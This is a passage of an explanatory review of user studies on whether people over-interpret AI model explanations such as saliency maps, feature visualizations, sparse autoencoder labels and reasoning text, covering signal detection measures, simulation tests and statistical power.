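# Whether people over-interpret model explanations, and how controlled studies can tell

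## What it means to over-interpret an explanation

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out why a model gives the outputs it does. Researchers usually study neural networks, which are programs that turn an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that the network acquires in training. Nobody can read those weights the way a programmer reads code, so researchers make something a person can look at, such as a heatmap over a photograph, a synthetic picture, a short label, or a page of text. Each is an explanation in the broad sense of anything a person receives as an account of why a model behaves as it does.

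People over-interpret an explanation when they draw a conclusion about the model that the explanation does not support. This is easy to do and hard to notice, because the person usually feels that they have understood something. Since the late 2010s, researchers have run controlled studies to test whether people do this, how badly, and under what conditions.

### Four kinds of explanation

An attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. Many methods compute the score from a gradient, which is roughly how much the output would change if one pixel or word changed slightly. For an image, the scores form a heatmap called a saliency map. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a typical case in which a network recognises a cat, the heatmap highlights the cat's ears, and the viewer concludes that ears matter most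 to the network's concept of a cat. For tabular data, the scores usually appear as a bar chart with one bar per variable.

A feature visualization is an image generated to strongly activate one unit inside a network. The unit can be a neuron, a channel (a set of neurons that apply the same filter across the image) or some other component whose activation, the number it outputs, a researcher can measure. The method starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) applied it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. Without constraints, the method produces high-frequency noise that activates the unit but means nothing to a person, so researchers add constraints that push the image towards looking natural. With the strongest constraints, it becomes unclear which parts of the image came from the network and which from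 the constraint. Even with constraints, the images can be hard to interpret. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reports that current methods still often produce unrecognizable images full of repetitive patterns and artifacts.

A clear picture can also mislead. The optimized image for one GoogLeNet channel has eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images together and rewarded them for differing from one another, some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward. The channel responds mostly to fur texture. One of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon of about the right colour and texture.

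Other units in the same network respond to a mix of things, such as cats, foxes and cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to produce units that each respond to one thing. It rewrites the activations of the first network as a weighted sum of many learned features. Training penalises it for poor reconstruction and for high total feature activation, so that only a few features are active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). One feature activates most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and is named after it.

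Because nobody can label millions of features by hand, a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most and proposes a short description. A scoring step, outlined in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), then checks whether the description predicts when the feature fires on other text. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats the advice to treat such labels only as hypotheses. This advice now has some practical importance, since Anthropic tried out sparse autoencoder features as an investigative tool in the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026.

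Reasoning text is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. It reads like an account of somebody thinking, so people may take it as one. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, used reasoning texts from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. In one example, the model has to work out how far James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. It restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and a few sentences later writes that each sprint is 60 metres. The restatement looks like the obvious source of the later sentence, but the model wrote a sentence with the same meaning even after the researchers deleted the restatement and had it continue. When they instead deleted a filler sentence about breaking the problem down step by step, the model wrote something different. Across 50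 questions about which sentence influenced a later one, 80 participants picked the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Deletion is a narrow test of dependence, because the 60 metres also appear in the problem, where the model could still find them. But the result is evidence against the idea that people can see what a sentence depended on just by reading the text.

### Two failures that look alike

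If someone comes away from an explanation with a false belief about the model, the explanation may have misdescribed the model, or it may have been accurate and the reader added something. These two cases look the same from outside.

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes, and plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which later work still cites for the distinction, points out that an explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce convincing sentences that may have nothing to do with the model's decision. The paper suggests that the worst case may be a judge who believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

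Some feature labels have low faithfulness. *DECODE* (2026) describes feature absorption, in which a feature seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions where a different feature activates instead. A label that names the concept is wrong about those exceptions, and studying the feature alone will not reveal them. The Golden Gate Bridge label is a milder case. Templeton and colleagues found that the feature's strongest activations are nearly all about the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that the text has nothing to do with the bridge most of the time the feature is active, and that naming features after their top examples gives a false sense of security.

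A reader can also over-interpret an explanation that has no fault. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) used models simple enough to inspect completely. One was a logistic regression that predicts a person's risk of chronic disease from measurements such as glucose, insulin and BMI. The model multiplies each measurement by a coefficient and adds up the results. The study's bar chart of importance plots the absolute size of each coefficient, so +0.8 and −0.8 give identical bars, even though the predicted risk rises with the measurement in the first case and falls in the second. The chart is faithful, but it doesn't show direction. If a reader sees a tall bar for BMI and concludes that a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk, they may be right, but they got the direction from their own medical knowledge and the chart doesn't support it.

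Readers can also over-interpret accurate feature labels. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception, but cautioned against reading much into their existence, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* describes a less obvious case, in which a correct description of one feature fits many others equally well. A reader who assumes that such a label identifies a single feature is over-interpreting it.

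The two failures need different remedies. A more faithful method doesn't stop readers from adding things that aren't in the explanation, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) traces some failures to how well the user understands the model's reasoning, regardless of how convincing the explanation is. Nobody can check faithfulness directly in a large model, so researchers use proxies. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Experimenters can therefore best attribute an error to the reader by using a model they understand completely or an explanation whose content they have removed.

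### How over-interpretation shows

Nobody can watch a reader over-interpret. What researchers can observe is the reader's answers, and there the habit leaves three signs.

One possible sign of over-interpretation is that predictions drawn from the explanation fail. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had people predict a language model's answer to a follow-up question, before and after they saw the model's explanation of its earlier answer. Some participants first predicted correctly using a simple rule of thumb, but after seeing the explanation they relied on a plausible-sounding detail that did not determine the model's answer. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the model then applied. A failed prediction is evidence that something went wrong, but we can't tell from it alone whether the explanation was bad or the person misread it.

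*A reader's interpretation can stay the same after everything the model learned is removed.* Leavitt and Morcos recount a 2018 experiment in which many saliency methods produced nearly identical maps after researchers replaced all of a network's trained weights with random ones. In many cases, a plain edge detector produced a similar map without access to any model. Someone who saw ears in the first map would also see them in the second, and could give the same account of a network that had learned nothing. The saliency methods are partly to blame for this kind of over-interpretation.

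*The reader asserts things outside the explanation's scope.* Xuan and colleagues showed people statements about a model and asked them to answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". One statement about the importance chart was that increasing BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. Anyone who answers "true" or "false" has over-interpreted the chart, even if the answer matches the model. Of the three signs, this one can be most directly attributed to the reader, because the chart is faithful by construction. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) later coined the term "leaky explanations" for simplifications that hide details needed to read them correctly. The nine people they interviewed generally read the stated information correctly, but when they wanted something the explanation did not contain, they often filled the gap with plausible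 assumptions about how it worked.

### Separating real signal from over-reading

A count of such errors is not enough, because a reader can over-interpret an explanation and still pick up something real from it. Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for judgements on noisy evidence, separately measures how readily people say yes and how well they can tell real cases from false ones. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows why this matters with a memory test. People see 25 faces, then see the same 25 again and say whether they have seen each one before. Anyone who says yes every time scores 100%, even with no memory of the faces, so the test has to include new ones. For the same reason, a study of explanations has to include some that are not genuine.

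The repair is to mix in explanations that carry no relevant information. Shuffled ones will do: each heatmap or label comes from some other output or unit than the one it supposedly explains, so it looks right and tells the reader nothing. For every item the reader says whether it is meaningful. A yes to a genuine explanation is a hit, and a yes to a shuffled one is a false alarm. Two measures follow from the two rates, here in the form that psychologists still use, for instance in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*:

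d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the evidence that genuine items produce in the reader's mind and the evidence that shuffled ones do. It is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the reader requires before saying yes. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) defines it as the distance from the neutral point, where neither answer is favoured. A negative c means the reader leans towards yes.

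A hypothetical reader calls 45 of 50 genuine explanations meaningful and 30 of 50 shuffled ones. The hit rate is 0.90 (z ≈ 1.28) and the false-alarm rate is 0.60 (z ≈ 0.25), so d′ ≈ 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 and c ≈ −½ (1.28 + 0.25) = −0.77. This reader can tell genuine explanations from shuffled ones moderately well, but still found meaning in most of the explanations that had none.

| Reader | Genuine called meaningful | Shuffled called meaningful | Correct | d′ | c |
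|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Ben | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 70% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Cleo | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 50% | 0.00 | −1.28 |

Ana and Ben are about equally good at telling real items from shuffled ones. Ben raises half as many false alarms because he wants more evidence before he says yes, so his higher percent correct makes him look better at the task. Cleo has the same hit rate as Ana but can't tell the items apart, and a study without shuffled items could not reveal this.

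The measure d′ is independent of the reader's bias only if both kinds of evidence follow normal curves of equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-spread assumption particularly suspect. Researchers can check it with graded ratings but not with yes/no answers. The criterion c also shifts with instructions and incentives, so a negative c describes how a person responded in a particular experiment. Saying yes often is reasonable if the experimenter has hinted that most of the items are genuine. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) already proposes this kind of scoring for explanations in recommender systems.

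### Why ratings cannot settle it

Asking people whether an explanation was clear and met their needs is much easier, and evaluations often do this, but the ratings measure how plausible the explanation seems. If people rate only genuine explanations, the study can't measure a false-alarm rate, and Cleo's enthusiasm counts for as much as Ben's. Leavitt and Morcos, who argue more broadly that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, observe that an evocative graphic can make people feel strongly that they understand, whether or not it is faithful. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that users' quality ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them anticipate the model's behavior.

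The alternative goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), in which Doshi-Velez and Kim objected that evaluations at the time relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers either showed that a system was useful in some application and inferred that it must be interpretable, or declared a class of models interpretable and optimized within it. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation. In the most demanding, experts do their real task, such as a diagnosis, with the explanation in hand. The least demanding involves no people and scores a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as sparsity, which makes sense once human experiments have validated the stand-in. At the middle level, lay people do simplified tasks, and the paper lists three possible experiments of this kind.

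In a binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one, which measures only plausibility. In forward simulation, they get an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim first described it, they also get the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. To make the task easier to run at scale, Hase and Bansal later had the experimenter change the input and the participant predict the new output.

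These tests measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's outputs. Unlike a rating, a prediction can be checked, because the experimenter can run the model and compare. Predictions are scored against the model's actual output, even when that output is wrong, so a participant who has understood the model should also be able to predict its mistakes.

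## Can people predict a model's output better after seeing an explanation?

Someone who correctly reads a faithful explanation should get better at predicting the model's output. Researchers have tested this since 2018 on image classifiers, text classifiers, models of tabular data and, most recently, language models. Most experiments found no clear improvement, a few found a large one, and in one, people got worse. But many of the studies were too small to detect a modest benefit, so they can't rule one out.

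### How to isolate the effect of an explanation

Simulation tests can easily give misleading scores. If an explanation includes the model's estimated probability that a film review is positive, people who see it while predicting the output for that review can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 experiment to prevent this and three other such problems.

They used two small neural networks. One classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from a table of facts about a person whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. Each was right a little over 80% of the time. The forward simulation test had four phases:

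1. Participants studied 16 examples, with the correct label and the model's output but no explanation.
2. They predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, this time with an explanation of each output.
4. They predicted the outputs for the inputs from phase 2 again.

The estimated effect of the explanations is the change in accuracy from phase 2 to phase 4. In the shorter counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's outputs for edited inputs twice. The first time, they saw only the original input, its correct label and the model's output for it. The second time, they also saw an explanation of that output.

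Because the tested items differ from the explained ones, people can't read the answer off the explanation. The first round of predictions provides a baseline, which matters because people can learn a lot about a model from examples alone. Hase and Bansal also chose the inputs so that the model was right on half of them. Otherwise, a participant who ignored the model and gave the correct label would agree with an 80%-accurate model 80% of the time, instead of 50%. Participants had to answer every item because some methods produce rules that cover few inputs, and those methods would look better than they are if people could skip the rest.

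Researchers still run tests without these controls. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified 20 texts from each of two datasets themselves. They then saw an explanation for each text and predicted the model's output on that same text. The models were right on 80–90% of these texts, so a participant could score well by knowing the right answer or finding it in the explanation.

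Hase and Bansal's design also has a weakness. Everyone made predictions first without explanations and then with them, and Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) objected in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that people may improve just from going over the material twice. But practice would have raised scores for every method, and most scores barely changed, so the effect was probably small.

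### Two gains among five methods

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some came back for a second test with a different method and dataset, which made 39 tests and 2,166 responses in total. Each test used one of five methods:

- LIME approximates the model near one input with a weighted sum, and lists the five features it used with their weights.
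- Anchor finds a rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model nearly always gives the same output.
- The prototype method shows the most similar case from a set that the model has learned to compare inputs with, and the features behind the similarity.
- The decision boundary method edits the input step by step until the output flips.
- The composite method combines the other four.

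LIME raised people's accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 20. The prototype method raised their accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.53 points, with an interval of about 1 to 18. No other change was clearly different from zero. Hase and Bansal tested 20 changes, because they looked at five methods on each kind of data and again on each kind of test. Even if explanations made no difference, about one result in 20 would reach the usual threshold for significance, so two out of 20 is weak evidence that either method works.

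One test item shows how people can predict wrongly without misreading an explanation. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed. After people had seen explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were right. Anchor's rule was that a sentence like this one containing "bittersweet" would very probably be classified as positive, which gives no information about how the model would classify the sentence without that word.

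Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its output. On the income data, the composite explanations had the second-highest average rating, 5.10, but changed participants' prediction accuracy by only 0.33 points. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct prediction, so ratings and accuracy may still be weakly related.

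### Giving people more to work with

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, compared how well explanations and plain experience of a model help people predict it. The model answered questions about photographs and had some predictable quirks, such as tending to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. Each of the 280 crowd workers saw one question paired with 100 photographs. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

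Workers who saw what the model had done on the first 50 photographs predicted its exact answers on the last 50 with 51% accuracy, compared with 21% for workers without feedback. When workers predicted whether the model would succeed or fail, feedback raised their accuracy by 13 percentage points. The researchers also tested three explanations, a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers and two types of heatmap. None made a significant difference, with or without feedback.

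The heatmaps seem to have contained some information that people didn't manage to use. A small neural network trained on the question and one type of heatmap predicted the model's failures with 73% accuracy, while a similar network trained on the question and ordinary image features got 65%. In a footnote, Chandrasekaran and colleagues mention that when they tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

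People may need to do more than look at fixed examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let 173 participants experiment with models that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People can do this task with only about 60% accuracy, so participants had few useful preconceptions. Participants guessed the model's output, then had three minutes to edit the review to push the model towards the opposite answer. During training, they could watch the output and the highlighted words update as they typed. By the end, a typical participant had seen the model's output on about 225 different texts. The study also alternated training and test reviews, because some of Hase and Bansal's participants had struggled to remember what they had learned.

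People still did not predict better with explanations. Arora and colleagues tested a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and BERT, a 2018 language model they trained further on this task. Participants who saw the regression's weights as highlights predicted its output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who did not. For BERT, participants predicted the output correctly 57.1% of the time without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% with them, depending on the explanation method.

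The result for logistic regression is more striking because the explanation shows the model's actual weights, so an unfaithful explanation can't be the cause. But the output depends on a sum over all the words in a review, and people can't add up dozens of small numbers in their heads.

Explanations did help one group edit reviews to change BERT's output. This group saw highlights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT, plus a list of the 20 words most associated with each class. After the explanations were removed, the group's edits flipped BERT's output on 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had never had explanations. Yet the same group was slightly worse at predicting BERT's output than people without explanations, so the prediction test did not detect something true and useful that the group had learned about the model.

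*Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) studied how people make sense of highlighted words on a similar task. When people couldn't make sense of the words, some ignored the highlights, and others made up explanations that had no basis in the model's behavior.

### When explanations make predictions worse

People predicted an algorithm's output less accurately after seeing explanations in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020). Crowd workers looked at photographs that the algorithm had misclassified. They were told the correct label and that the algorithm had got it wrong, then picked the algorithm's answer from five options. One group also saw five saliency maps, made with three methods. In the better controlled of two experiments, which used 200 images and separate groups of workers, accuracy was 0.73 without the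 maps and 0.63 with them. The earlier experiment found a similar drop, from 0.81 to 0.73.

The maps reduced people's accuracy mainly on two kinds of error. Accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.66 when the classifier had confused things that look alike, and from 0.59 to 0.41 when it had probably relied on the background, as when it labelled a bathroom "shower curtain". The maps made no significant difference for errors where the classifier had used only part of the object, or the wrong object.

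The four wrong options were random picks from 1,000 labels, so a worker without maps could usually do well by choosing the option that best matched the object in the photograph. The maps plausibly caused the first drop by giving workers a reason to abandon this strategy. If so, workers over-interpreted the maps, but Shen and Huang did not test this, and they suggest other causes. The maps may have been poor, especially on images the classifier had got wrong, or heatmaps may be a bad format for this purpose. A few careless workers could also account for part of the gap, because the 1,000 answers in the group with maps came from only 42 workers and the significance test compared images, not workers.

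In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation with 950 people, 50 in each study. In one task, people saw a photograph of a bird and four heatmaps, each for a different species, with the names hidden. They had to pick the heatmap for the species the model had chosen. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, people were correct 69% of the time when the model was right about the bird and 54% when it was wrong. BagNet adds up the evidence in each heatmap and picks the class with the highest total, so people only had to find the reddest map, but they were correct just 50% and 30% of the time.

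So people can get some information from heatmaps. But Kim and colleagues compared their participants' performance with chance, not with that of people who saw no explanation, because with the names hidden, those people would have had no basis for a prediction. The study therefore can't show whether a heatmap helps people predict better than they would without one.

HIVE's best-known finding also lacks a comparison group that saw no explanations. People saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With Grad-CAM on birds, they accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the incorrect ones. If we treat these as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.15 and c about −0.52, meaning that people tended to accept predictions and could barely distinguish correct ones from incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but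 people may be inclined to believe a bird classifier with or without a heatmap.

### Where explanations help

The clearest positive results come from Colin and colleagues, who tested six attribution methods on three pairs of classes. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers and analysed the 723 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, which avoids the practice problem. In each of three rounds, they saw five training images with the model's output and a heatmap, then seven test images without heatmaps. The training images stayed on screen so nobody had to remember them. One control group saw no heatmaps, and another saw maps of what stands out visually in the photograph, computed without access to the model.

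Accuracy in the last round was as follows:

| Task | No heatmap | Heatmap unrelated to the model | Best of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 61.4% | 84.1% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 48.5% | 62.6% |

Picking the best of six methods exaggerates the benefit, but three methods significantly beat the baseline over all three rounds on the husky task, and three did on the leaf task. None did on the fox task. Heatmaps unrelated to the model did not help on the husky task, so the benefit there can't come simply from seeing a colourful image.

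The husky classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. Once a heatmap has highlighted the snow a few times, the rule is obvious. The fox task is harder because the two species look alike. A highlighted ear shows that the model used the ear, but not whether its length, shape or colour mattered.

To test this idea, Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions looked across the two classes. The more similar they were, the less the heatmaps helped. The idea makes sense, but the study had only three tasks, and at least one result doesn't fit. In the leaf task, a method called integrated gradients highlighted regions about as similar across the classes as any method did in the fox task, and it still helped. The usual measures of faithfulness did not predict which methods would be useful. If anything, methods that scored as more faithful were slightly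 less useful.

The other successes roughly fit the same pattern. LIME helped on the income data, where it lists a few named facts about a person and the direction each one pushes the output. Language-model explanations also helped when they stated a criterion that the model then applied. In these cases, the output depends largely on something a person can recognise in a new input, and the explanation shows it. The output for hotel reviews depends instead on many small contributions, and the output for foxes depends on a detail that the heatmap leaves out.

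An explanation can also improve people's predictions less if they can already predict the model from common sense or feedback. In the husky experiment, half of the classifier's outputs were wrong, so people could not predict them reliably by identifying the animal themselves.

Many people can't predict a model's output well even when its explanations are correct. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated both a classifier and its explanations, so they knew exactly which part of each input determined the output. The inputs were artificial line charts, so nobody could have prior knowledge about them. Each of 200 participants saw highlights that overlapped with the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and used them to predict the classifier's decisions. Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but people did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and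 the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The difference was mainly in how many people worked out how to predict the classifier. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance.

### Language models that explain themselves

Most of these experiments used small classifiers, with heatmaps or weights as the explanations. People now more often see explanations that a language model has written about its own answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, from January 2026, tested such explanations with GPT-4, a 2023 model. Participants predicted its answers to follow-up questions. For example, a yes/no question about a car was followed by one about whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car.

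The 28 human participants were right 61.4% of the time before seeing the explanations and 63.4% afterwards, a gain of about 15 correct answers out of 700. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% interval around the difference is roughly ±5 points, so the study can't distinguish this gain from zero. The paper acknowledges its limited statistical power for small effects, but its abstract still describes a consistent improvement for both humans and language models.

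The study also used two language models as judges in place of the human participants, and their gains were much larger, averaging about 31 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. These gains shouldn't be read as estimates for people, because on the questions that people answered too, the model judge agreed with the human prediction only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports signs from other experiments that language models in this role mostly solve the task themselves and make little use of the explanation. Researchers still use counterfactual simulation, as in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which compares attributions put into words with the reasons that language models give for their own answers.

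### Feeling surer without predicting better

In the GPT-4 study, participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5 after they saw the explanations, while their accuracy hardly changed. This is roughly what we would expect if people treat a fluent explanation as evidence that they know what the model will do next.

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, separates objective understanding, which researchers must measure with a task, from subjective understanding, which they usually measure with a questionnaire. The two measures often don't match. Kim and colleagues asked people three times how well they understood the explanation method. Their average rating was 3.7 out of 5 after the instructions and 3.8 after the task, then fell to 3.5 after they saw their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and none said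 they had done better.

Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings correlated with their accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct. Outside an experiment, people don't know in advance whether an explanation is fully correct, so they can't know whether their sense of understanding reflects their accuracy. However, Baer and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and each level of correctness had only about 50 participants.

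### What the null results can rule out

A study that finds no significant gain may have been unable to find one. Suppose people predict a model correctly 65% of the time without explanations, and explanations raise this to 70%. The number of independent responses that each group needs, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold, is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

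where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. With 0.65 and 0.70, this gives 7.84 × 0.4375 / 0.0025, or about 1,370 responses per group. A rise to 75% would need about 330, and a rise to 80% about 135.

Hase and Bansal had between 179 and 320 responses per method. With 200 responses in each group, the chance of detecting a five-point gain is about 19%. The true gain would have to be about 13 points for that chance to reach 80%.

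Responses from the same person are also not independent, since some people are better at the task than others. Hase and Bansal got about 55 responses from each test, or four tests per combination of method and dataset, so 200 responses may carry as much information as a much smaller number from separate people. On the other hand, they compared the same people on the same items before and after, which removes some of the noise. The formula is therefore only a rough guide. The published confidence intervals are a better one, because they come from the actual data:

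| Study | Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | Anchor, film reviews | +1.7 | −7.7 to +11.1 |
| Hase and Bansal | Decision boundary, film reviews | −1.9 | −15.2 to +11.3 |
| Hase and Bansal | Composite, income data | +0.3 | −10.0 to +10.6 |
| Arora and colleagues | Word weights, logistic regression | +2.3 | −2.1 to +6.7 |
| Arora and colleagues | LIME, BERT | 0.0 | −5.5 to +5.4 |
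| Arora and colleagues | Highlights and word list, BERT | −1.7 | −6.9 to +3.6 |

These intervals are hard to reconcile with a gain as large as the 21 points that Grad-CAM produced on huskies and wolves. They easily include a gain of five points, and Hase and Bansal's also include a loss of five. Arora and colleagues' intervals are narrower, and the one for LIME excludes a gain much above five points on that task. So the null results are good evidence against the idea that explanations generally make a model transparent to people, but weak evidence that explanations have no effect.

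### Why a failed prediction is not proof of over-reading

Even a perfectly precise null result would not show that people had over-interpreted the explanations, because accuracy can stay the same for other reasons. Participants may have ignored the explanations or forgotten them by the time of the test. They may have correctly read an explanation that was unfaithful to the model. They may have understood a rule that did not apply to the test item, as with "bittersweet", or learned which words matter without being able to add up their effects.

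A fall in accuracy is stronger evidence of over-interpretation, because people who ignore an explanation should stay at their baseline. Shen and Huang's result is therefore the most suggestive of the group, despite its weaknesses. But accuracy can also fall because the explanation misdescribes the model. And the average change can be zero when an explanation helps some people and misleads others. Researchers could check for this by counting how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, but most of these studies report only the average.

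It also helps to ask people what rule they think the model is using, not only what it will do. Baer and colleagues did this, and some participants who accurately predicted the classifier's output described the wrong pattern. With a prediction test alone, these participants would have appeared to understand the model.

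## Can people tell what a single unit responds to?

People may fail to predict a whole model because its output depends on too many things at once. A single unit is simpler, and many interpretability researchers study units first, hoping to work up to the whole network. Since 2020, experimenters have shown people a unit's feature visualization, or the photographs that activate it most, and tested whether they can predict what else will activate it. People do well when choosing between extreme cases and much worse otherwise. A set of examples with an obvious theme can also suggest the wrong concept.

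### Why researchers expected the images to show causes

A feature visualization comes from the gradient of a unit's activation. If x is the image and a(x) is the activation, the computer repeats a small step many times:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is the step size. Each pixel gets a little brighter or darker, whichever raises the activation. Between steps, the software usually shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so the result doesn't depend on the exact position of every pixel. The finished image usually activates the unit much more strongly than photographs do.

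An alternative to optimizing an image is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. But things in photographs tend to occur together. Dog eyes usually come with dog faces, so a few photographs of dogs can't show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the whole face. Optimization adds only what raises the activation. *Feature Visualization* therefore argued that optimization separates the causes of a unit's behavior from things that merely correlate with them.

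This may not hold, because the constraints that make the images look natural also affect what appears in them, and the input that activates a unit most may reveal little about how the unit responds to other inputs. Even if an image does isolate what activates the unit, a person still has to recognise it.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people could use these images to predict activations. CNN stands for convolutional neural network, a type of image model that includes GoogLeNet, whose channels they used. Each trial went as follows:

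1. The participant saw nine reference images that strongly activate one channel and nine that activate it least. The references were either all feature visualizations or all photographs.
2. Two new photographs appeared between them, one from the top of the channel's range and one from the bottom.
3. The participant picked the photograph that they thought would activate the channel more, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.
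4. The screen showed the right answer.

The ten participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% of the time with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the useful information must have come from the references. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% versus 91%.

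Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to work best. The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. They argue that testing on photographs is right because people mainly want to know how a unit behaves on natural images.

People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. Participants were also not significantly better on hand-picked channels than on random ones, so there is little evidence here that hand-picking, which is common in published feature visualizations, makes the method look better than it is. With ten participants, though, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

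The scores are high partly because the test photographs came from opposite extremes. One GoogLeNet channel responds mostly to fur texture, but its feature visualization looks like the top of a dog's head. A participant who thinks it detects dogs' heads might have to choose between a furry animal and a truck, and would correctly pick the animal. Exposing the mistake would require a harder pair, such as a smooth-coated dog and a fur rug.

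Borowski and colleagues deliberately chose extreme photographs to estimate the best performance people could reach. They warn that the results may not carry over to less extreme images. They also report often being surprised that participants had found the right answer, and being unable to explain how. So a score of 92% means that people can usually distinguish the images a channel responds to most from those it responds to least. Someone can do that with a rough or even a wrong idea of what the channel detects.

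### Predicting what happens when part of the image disappears

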